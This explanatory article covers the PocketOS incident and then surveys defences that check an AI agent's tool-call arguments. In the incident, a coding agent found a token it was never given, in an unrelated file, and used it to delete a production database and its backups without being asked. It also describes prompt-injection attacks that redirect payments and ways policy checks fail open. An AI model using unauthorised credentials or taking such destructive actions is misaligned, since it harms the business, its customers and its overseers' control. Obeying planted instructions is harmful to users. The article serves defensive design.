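Another customer discovered the difference eleven days before PocketOS did. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer used the API to delete one of them and chose the one with the production data. A Railway employee answered that the API "bypasses this safeguard" and that the deletion was permanent. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. Abdelwahab later said that Cursor's agent had used a "legacy endpoint", but the employee had quoted Railway's API documentation, which gives volume deletion as an ordinary example.

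Crane says that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, citing a warning in the documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. That warning doesn't establish where the backups were stored, and The Daily WTF doubts that they were literally in the volume. According to Abdelwahab, the API's deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable on the website, but Railway kept separate "disaster backups" at another site. The location made little difference to Crane that weekend, because a single request had removed the data and every backup he could reach.

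A customer, tlonny, had raised this risk earlier in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The customer often wiped test volumes and worried about accidentally wiping production one day and losing the backups too.

### Which designs would have helped

Nobody has rerun the incident with a different design, so the last column of this table is inference.

| Fault | Alternative design | Probable effect on April 24 |
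|---|---|---|
| The agent could find a credential by searching files | the agent can read only the task's files and receives a credential for staging | the agent has no means of deleting production data |
| The token permitted every operation | a token that permits only changes to web addresses | Railway refuses to delete any volume |
| The agent didn't verify its target | a deletion request must state the environment | Railway refuses, or deletes only the staging instance |
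| The API deleted at once | deletion takes effect after 48 hours | the service goes down, but PocketOS can restore the volume |
| Deleting the volume removed its backups | a daily copy under a separate account | PocketOS loses at most about a day of data |

The first design addresses ambient authority over files. The agent could presumably read the token because Cursor ran it with the developer's access to the disk, and the token worked for anyone who presented it. Unlike the deputy in Miller, Yee and Shapiro's key-ring example, the agent had no stranger directing it, and it went looking for a token that nobody had given it for the job.

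A token limited to web addresses would have been the most dependable of the five designs, because it would have worked whatever the agent believed and whichever volume it named. The third design is the least certain to have worked, because it assumes that the agent would have written "staging" in the new field, and the only evidence for that is the agent's own explanation.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been long enough. A delay protects data only if somebody notices in time and the same token can't end it early. The separate copy also has to be beyond the token's reach. An account token covers every workspace the user can access, so a copy in a second workspace would have been exposed too. Railway's guide to database backups recommends exports that the customer fully controls.

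Crane's first demand is a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because most cloud providers don't ask for one and a valid credential is usually enough evidence that the caller intends the request. Here it was poor evidence, because Crane had created the token for another purpose. Adding a "yes, I am sure" field to the request wouldn't help, since the agent could fill it in. A message to a person probably would, but it would also halt every script that routinely deletes volumes, sometimes at night. A delay would leave those scripts working, so it is the better default.

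### Recovery and repairs

On the Saturday, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane's post is therefore out of date about the permanent loss, but not about the weekend's disruption.

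Railway changed the API first. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, extends the 48-hour delay to volumes deleted through the API, and Abdelwahab says the company now delays deletion of the backups too. Wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it, may still be dangerous. Railway's *Backups* still warns that a wipe deletes all of a volume's backups. In May, a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, offered the 48-hour window for a deleted volume but was less hopeful about a wiped one.

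By September, customers could also restore a database to an earlier moment from the command line. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) explains that the restored copy becomes a separate service and leaves the original unchanged. A person or agent who picks the wrong moment can therefore try again.

The tokens have changed less. Abdelwahab promised to revisit how customers choose them, but the documentation still lists the same three kinds and no way to limit a token to particular operations. Railway's *Access groups*, a page on restricting which projects colleagues can see, warns that those restrictions don't apply to workspace tokens and tells customers to treat such a token as administrator access.

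Railway offers finer control through OAuth, which its MCP server uses. Railway's page on consent explains that the user picks which workspaces or projects to share, and an application can request access as a viewer, member or administrator. Abdelwahab says this server has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is too strong, because if one of the tools deletes volumes, an agent can still give it the wrong volume, and only a check on each call could catch that. Connecting through MCP also doesn't remove an old token from a file on the same machine.

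Railway has published instructions telling AI agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job and never to write one into source code. But in the same instructions, it tells agents working in a user's terminal to use the command-line tool, which stores a login session on the machine. The session comes from the user's own login, so it presumably gives the agent the same access as the user. An agent that follows this advice while fixing a staging server may again have access to production.

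Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident by the time of the recovery, and Cursor does not appear to have made any later change public.

### The agent, the customer and the provider

Nobody asked the agent to delete anything. Crane stresses that it was running what he describes as the most capable model on sale, with explicit safety rules in the project's settings. In its reply, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule doesn't explicitly cover deleting a cloud volume, but a careful engineer would have applied it there too. The incident supports Crane's conclusion that written instructions to a model can't be the only safeguard.

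The Daily WTF says Cursor requires human approval for every action through another company's MCP server unless the user has exempted it, and accuses the PocketOS team of switching such protections off. However, the agent sent its request from the command line, not through Railway's MCP server, and neither account gives PocketOS's approval settings for commands. Crane's warnings about Railway's MCP server also concern a route the agent didn't take.

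PocketOS's clearest mistake was leaving the token where the agent could read it. The Daily WTF assumes the token was in the company's source code, but Crane says only that it was in an unrelated file. In Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the head of a security company asks why anyone gave an AI agent production credentials. By Crane's account, nobody did so deliberately, and he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. That is believable, given how many others misread Railway's tokens, but it doesn't excuse relying on a three-month-old backup.

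Railway's design seems to deserve most of the blame for the size of the loss, though the agent's conduct explains why the request was sent. Railway provided no token that could manage web addresses without also being able to delete the database, and its API skipped a delay that its website had offered for eight months.

A single incident can show that an agent with explicit rules against destructive actions could find a credential and use it for one, but not how often this happens. Agents that met a similar mismatch and stopped to ask would not have led to a viral post, and there is no comparison with another model given the same files. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page still says the deletion "reportedly" happened. The closest comparison is antjanlaban's lost volume, where a customer, apparently without an agent, made the same call to the same API and also chose the wrong target.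 A more careful model would therefore not have made Railway's API safe.

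## Checking the arguments of an AI agent's tool calls

PocketOS's token permitted deletions everywhere in the account, so Railway had no reason to refuse the agent's request. The application that runs an agent can check a request more strictly before sending it, because it has the user's instructions. By default, common libraries for building agents check only that the agent may use a tool, then run it with whatever values the model wrote.

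### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

An application gives the model a list of available tools and the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a call, such as search_files with the query "invoice" and the folder "projects", and the application's code runs it. Tool-level permission determines which tools the agent may use, while call-level permission determines whether it may call a tool with specific argument values.

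The distinction matters most when outsiders can influence the model. In prompt injection, somebody puts instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, while a planted message names a different recipient, Mallory. The agent still calls the payment tool with the right amount, so a check on the tool's name passes. Checking the format of the arguments doesn't help either, because Mallory's account number is as well formed as BillPay's.

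### A search without a folder

A rule that checks the arguments can still fail if one of them is missing. Suppose a company's file store has 40 folders of 25 files each, and a user asks an agent to find unpaid invoices in the projects folder. The search tool takes a query and, optionally, a folder. The application refuses any call that names a folder other than "projects".

| Folder in the call | Result of the check | Files searched |
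|---|---|---|
| projects | pass | 25 |
| payroll | refuse | 0 |
| none | pass | 1,000 |

In the last row, the check has no folder to compare, and the tool searches everywhere by default. The delete service that accepted a request without a file name had the same flaw, but its owner would soon notice 999 missing files. A search is harder to notice because it deletes nothing. The payroll results enter the model's context, and the model may later include them in an email to a client.

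This can happen without an attacker. The tool's description lists the folder as optional, so a model that doesn't know where something is may sensibly leave the folder out of its search.

### Filters that disappear

Many tools pass their arguments to a database. Prisma, a database query library for JavaScript and TypeScript, drops any filter whose value is undefined, which is JavaScript's value for anything that hasn't been set. Prisma's *Null and undefined* gives an example with four users. A query for users whose name is null returns the one user without a name, but a query for users whose name is undefined returns all four. A command to delete the users whose ID is undefined deletes every user.

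The result also depends on how the program combines its filters. If the only filter is undefined, Prisma returns every row under AND or NOT, and none under OR. AND and OR then behave like access policies, where an empty list of restrictions allows everything and an empty list of grants allows nothing. When a program asks for one record and the filter is undefined, Prisma returns the first row in the table, so the caller gets a real user who may be unrelated to the request.

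Prisma strongly recommends an option called strictUndefinedChecks, which raises an error if a program sets a field to undefined. A programmer who wants to leave out a field writes Prisma.skip, which a reviewer can see. But strictUndefinedChecks is still a preview feature that developers have to turn on.

TypeORM, a similar library, has made the strict behaviour its default. In an older version, a search with a null user ID returned all rows, according to TypeORM's *null and undefined handling*. The current version raises an error for null and undefined values, as TypeORM's *Handling null and undefined values in where conditions* explains. However, if the program omits the field, TypeORM still applies no filter and raises no error. A search tool that copies only the arguments the model supplied would therefore never trigger the error. In TypeORM's lower-level query builder, a null or undefined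 value matches no rows.

### What three toolkits check

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of three toolkits in June: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are libraries for building agents, and a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic searched specific versions of each for code that checks a call's actual values against a policy, and refuses by default, before the tool acts.

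| Toolkit | Default checks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | the tool exists and, usually, the arguments have the right format | the tool runs with the model's values |
| LlamaIndex | the tool exists | the tool runs with the model's values |
| Stripe's toolkit | the developer has enabled the action, and the Stripe key permits it | the toolkit forwards the amount, customer and other values to Stripe |

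Mellafe Zuvic calls these checks "capability gating", although a tool name on a list is not a capability in Hardy's sense. In a demonstration with LangChain and a simulated shop, a fixed model output contained a request to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's normal code made the change. A companion demonstration with LlamaIndex had the same result.

This finding concerns the libraries' defaults, and developers who use them can add their own checks or require human approval. The audit reports no vulnerability in any of the products, and it didn't cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may check more. The libraries' developers can reasonably say that they can't know which payout accounts a shop trusts. But they could block a payment tool from running until someone supplies a policy. At present, a developer who writes no policy gets a tool that accepts any well-formed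 call.

The risk also depends on how often models attempt such calls. In a companion test, Mellafe Zuvic measured average attempt rates of 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. The planted instructions presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the task. One flagship made no unauthorised attempts, but a developer can't rely on that if the application switches to a cheaper model.

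### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed control, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It makes its decision in ordinary code, without consulting a model:

1. If the policy doesn't list the tool, refuse.
2. If an argument that the policy restricts has a value outside its allowed set, refuse.
3. If the tool moves money, refuse unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
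4. If the tool needs a key that prevents the same action from running twice, refuse if the key is missing.
5. Allow the call only if it passes every step, and treat any error as a refusal.

The operator writes the policy, and no part of it may come from a model, even indirectly. Otherwise an injected instruction that changed a tool call's recipient could also add the new recipient to the allowed set.

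ScopeGate allowed none of 48 fixed test inputs, which included altered account names, misspelt tools and odd amounts. In a second test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and could try again. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused them all. Of the other 11 rounds, nine produced malformed calls and two produced legitimate ones. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate test calls.

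These results are encouraging for a prototype but are weak evidence of general security. One person designed the control, the attacks and the policy, and all payments were simulated. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to measure how often ScopeGate wrongly refuses such calls. A control that wrongly refused one in ten would still allow all ten about a third of the time.

### A payment of "not a number"

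The fixed tests did find a flaw in an earlier version of ScopeGate. Computers use a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for the result of a calculation such as zero divided by zero. Any comparison that asks whether NaN is larger or smaller than something is false. With a ceiling of $500, two ways of writing the check give different results:

| Amount | Refuse if amount > 500 | Allow only if finite and 0 ≤ amount ≤ 500 |
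|---|---|---|
| 300 | allow | allow |
| 900 | refuse | refuse |
| −100 | allow | refuse |
| NaN | allow | refuse |

The early version used a naive comparison, so an amount of NaN passed. A payment service might reject that amount, but the ceiling did not block it. The published version uses the check in the right-hand column, which also rejects negative amounts. As with the delete service, the safe check accepts only values that it explicitly allows.

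### Arguments that the policy doesn't list

ScopeGate's published algorithm handles the example search well if the policy restricts the folder. It looks in the call for each argument that the policy names. If the model left out the folder, the lookup returns an empty value, and ScopeGate refuses the call because that value is not in the allowed set.

But the algorithm applies "default deny" only to tools. It checks the arguments that the policy restricts and ignores any others in the call. Suppose the search tool also accepts include_shared, which extends the search to folders that colleagues have shared with the user. If the policy doesn't mention this argument, no step examines it, and the model can set it to true. If the policy lists the tool but restricts none of its arguments, the second step has nothing to check, so every folder passes.

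ScopeGate's actual code may be stricter than the printed algorithm. The 48 test inputs can't show whether it is, because none of the attack types Mellafe Zuvic lists adds an extra argument. The fix is short, since the code only has to refuse any call with an argument the policy doesn't name.

### AgentCap: a token for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, go further and have the application issue a signed token for every approved call. The model states a purpose along with its call, and a policy engine outside the model makes seven checks:

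| Check | The engine refuses if |
|---|---|
| Agent's status | it has suspended the agent |
| Tool | the tool is not in the policy's catalogue |
| Source of protected arguments | a value comes only from untrusted content |
| Purpose | the policy doesn't permit this purpose for this tool |
| Trust score | the agent's score is below the tool's threshold |
| Earlier steps | the agent lacks a valid token for a required step, such as checking the balance |
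| Combinations | the agent already holds a permission that must not go with this one |

The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, along with a time limit and a maximum number of calls. In the example policy for sending money, a token lasts 30 seconds and works once. A separate gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool.

The check on purpose offers limited protection, because a model under an attacker's influence can state any purpose the policy permits. The check on sources offers more. If the attacker's account number appears only in a document the agent has read, the engine refuses it as a recipient, but it accepts a number that also appears in the user's instructions. This check matters because the resource in the example token, "bank_account/transfers", covers transfers to anyone.

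Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They ran each model with and without it:

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss of task success when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
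| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The reduction in successful attacks is large and was measured on 949 attacked tasks in AgentDojo and 1,054 in InjecAgent. The effect on ordinary tasks is harder to judge because AgentDojo had only 97 of them and InjecAgent only 51. The losses in the last column amount to three, seven, six and three tasks, from single runs.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also compared AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system that has a model write the policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the agent completed 78.35% of ordinary tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent. They explain that Progent's policies often blocked legitimate values nobody had anticipated. However, they wrote AgentCap's policies themselves, using the tool formats and the descriptions of the test tasks, and froze them before the runs. A company can't see its users' future requests,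 so its policies would probably fit less well.

Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o aimed only to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a source that the policy hadn't labelled untrusted. In both of those cases, AgentCap failed open because somebody had left an entry out of the policy.

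Refusals can also have lasting effects. An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refused call multiplies it by 0.7. The example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money, so one refusal would block payments. At the published recovery rate, the agent would need 79 normal results in a row before it could send money again. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings for the trust score and found that none blocked a legitimate request, but each trial contained only one such request.

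### ToolFence: values from the user's task

ToolFence starts from what the user asked for. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model receives the user's request and the tools' formats, and writes a list of permitted calls. It gives each argument one of three rules:

- attested: the value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record
- derived: the value must come from a stated field in the output of a stated tool during this session
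- free: the agent may choose the value

In the search example, the folder would be attested as "projects" and the query could take any value. For the payment to BillPay, both the recipient and the amount would be attested, and the permission could be used only once. Ordinary code then checks each call against the list of permissions. If a necessary step is missing from the list, another isolated model reviews the proposed call and can add a permission for it.

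ToolFence requires the permission's declared arguments to cover every argument in the call, so it would refuse include_shared unless the permission declared it. The published rules also require every sensitive argument to have the right value, but they are less clear about an argument that the permission declares and the call omits. A search without a folder has no wrong value, so it passes if the code goes through the call's arguments. If the code goes through the permission's rules instead, it finds the folder missing and refuses the search. ScopeGate's algorithm has the opposite weakness. A safe check needs to go through both the call's arguments and the permission's rules.

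Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with a dozen other defences on four collections of attacks. The table gives some results for the model Qwen3-max. In CaMeL, one model plans from the user's request while another handles untrusted data. AttriGuard tests whether the agent would still make a call if outside text had less influence on it. AgentLAB's attacks unfold over many steps.

| Defence | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentLAB attacks that succeeded |
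|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 35.2% |
| AttriGuard | 61.2% | 0% | 38.1% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 29.4% |

ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in all 15 combinations of model and test that Li and colleagues completed. On AgentDojo, all three defences in the table stopped every attack, but agents completed more of their ordinary work with ToolFence. It took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

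Li and colleagues then removed parts of ToolFence to measure what each contributed. In a test with the model Llama 3.3 70B, dropping the checks on argument values raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Task success under attack rose by only 0.7 points, so the checks had barely reduced it. Removing the ability to add permissions during a task barely changed attack success, but task success fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% for an agent with no defence.

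This result is relevant to whether models should write permissions. Mellafe Zuvic would rule out ToolFence's method because models write its permissions. Li and colleagues answer that the first model never sees untrusted content. The reviewing model is more exposed because it judges calls that planted text may have prompted. They report that attacks spread over several records can lead it to approve permissions that are too broad. For an assistant that handles varied requests, the gain in completed tasks seems worth that risk. A refund tool has few legitimate uses, so an operator can and should write its policy by hand.

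In a further experiment, a check on the tool alone allowed 254 of 285 unauthorised proposed calls. Adding a check on where values came from reduced this to 231, also requiring the right stage of the task reduced it to 118, and then limiting the number of uses reduced it to 5. Li and colleagues had added many calls that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier one, so the size of each reduction partly reflects how they built the test.

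### Narrower authority for sub-agents

An agent often hands parts of a task to other agents. Suppose a lead agent is allowed to read and edit files in the projects and contracts folders, and it asks a helper agent to find unpaid invoices. The helper only needs to search the projects folder.

AgentCap lets the lead agent give the helper a token derived from its own. The new token must have the same action and resource. It can't allow more calls or last longer than the original, and it must allow fewer further handovers. In tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to exceed these limits or reuse a token in an unrelated session. But because the resource must stay the same, the lead agent can't narrow a token for both folders to one for projects. The helper would need a separate token from the policy engine, and could get one only if the policy's author had defined projects as its own resource.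 One advantage of the rule is that the gateway only has to check whether two resources are equal, not whether one path or pattern lies inside another.

Other designs let the holder narrow the target. In an example in *CAPMAS* (2026), a lead agent adds a condition limiting its macaroon to the "Projects" domain, then gives the macaroon to a manager agent. The manager adds a condition limiting it to reading and passes it to a database agent.

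Tenuo, a software company, sells a similar system based on signed "warrants". A warrant lists the tools an agent may call, the permitted values of their arguments and an expiry time. In the company's example, the code refuses to send an agent's email to any address that doesn't end in "@company.com". As with a macaroon, a holder can derive a narrower warrant for another agent without contacting the issuer. Tenuo claims that a service can verify a warrant in less than 50 microseconds.

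A warrant is also tied to a secret key, and the agent must prove that it has the key each time it uses the warrant. A copied warrant is therefore useless without the key, unlike a copy of the Railway token. The key requirement wouldn't have stopped PocketOS's agent if the key had been in the same file as the warrant.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes Tenuo's format as an internet standard. Under the proposal, the final service can verify the whole chain of tokens itself if it has the original issuer's public key. The document is one person's draft and has no official standing yet.

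### Repairing the search tool

Before checking a call, the application should fill in any missing arguments exactly as the search tool would. The omitted folder becomes "all folders", which is not "projects", so the call fails even the original rule. This requires the application to know the tool's defaults. If another company runs the tool on an MCP server, it can change a default without warning, and the application's copy will then be wrong. When the developer controls both the application and the tool, it is more reliable for the tool to fill in its own defaults and then run the check.

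The tool should also require a folder, so that neither side has to interpret a blank. The drawback is that the agent must find out which folder the user means. It may have to ask, or it may guess, as PocketOS's agent apparently did when it assumed that a volume belonged only to staging. An error message that lists the permitted folders makes a guess less likely to fail, but the agent still can't tell from the list which folder is right. The tool's other optional arguments still need their defaults filled in.

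The check should then refuse any call with an argument that the policy doesn't list. If the tool's developer later adds include_shared and turns it on by default, the completed call will contain an unlisted argument and fail. Without this rule, the search would silently include the shared folders. Someone has to review each such update before the agent can use the tool again, and some legitimate tasks will fail in the meantime.

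Some users need to search everything. The application can offer this as a separate tool, search_all_files, or as an explicit value "all" that needs its own permission. A blank value should never have that effect. If the application asks the user to approve each full search, approval may soon become a habit. Li and colleagues point out that users accept the vast majority of such prompts. Permission to search everything is also still a wildcard, so it will cover folders that the user's colleagues create later.

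Once a folder passes the check, the application should find it and give the tool a handle to it rather than only its name, because somebody could rename a folder or change a link before the search begins. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a monitor outside the model that controlled which files an agent could delete. None of the 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted area succeeded. In 34 of them, the path contained a symbolic link that a check on the text alone would have missed.

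Karp's map from names to capabilities fits this step well. It has an entry for "projects" but none for "payroll", and none for an empty name unless somebody adds one. Karp suggests a service that looks up the name and forwards the search to the right folder, which avoids a separate request for the capability. Many existing tools accept only names, however, so developers would have to change them or put such a service in front of them. A shared server should also bind the handle to the user. Databases may be harder. Before proposing the map, Karp asked whether capabilities could help with database queries. Vinícius dos Santos Oliveira doubted it, because folders are natural units to share and queries have no clear equivalent. For a search tool that uses a database, somebody would first have to define such a unit, perhaps the records of one customer.

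Finally, the lead agent should give its helper a token that permits only searching, and only in projects. An instruction planted in one of the invoices then can't make the helper read or edit the contracts. But the lead agent has to predict what the helper will need. If an invoice refers to a contract, the helper must ask for more access, and the lead agent has to decide whether the request is genuine.

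After all six changes, the agent can still choose a target that is permitted but wrong. If it searches one permitted folder when the user meant another, every check passes. In 31 of 42 such trials in Leong's experiment, an agent with a valid, limited token deleted files that the token covered. ToolFence's five remaining errors had a similar cause. All came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the number matched its source.

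A delay like Railway's gives people time to notice a mistaken deletion. It doesn't help with a mistaken search, because the model has already read the files and can repeat their contents in an ordinary reply without calling another tool.
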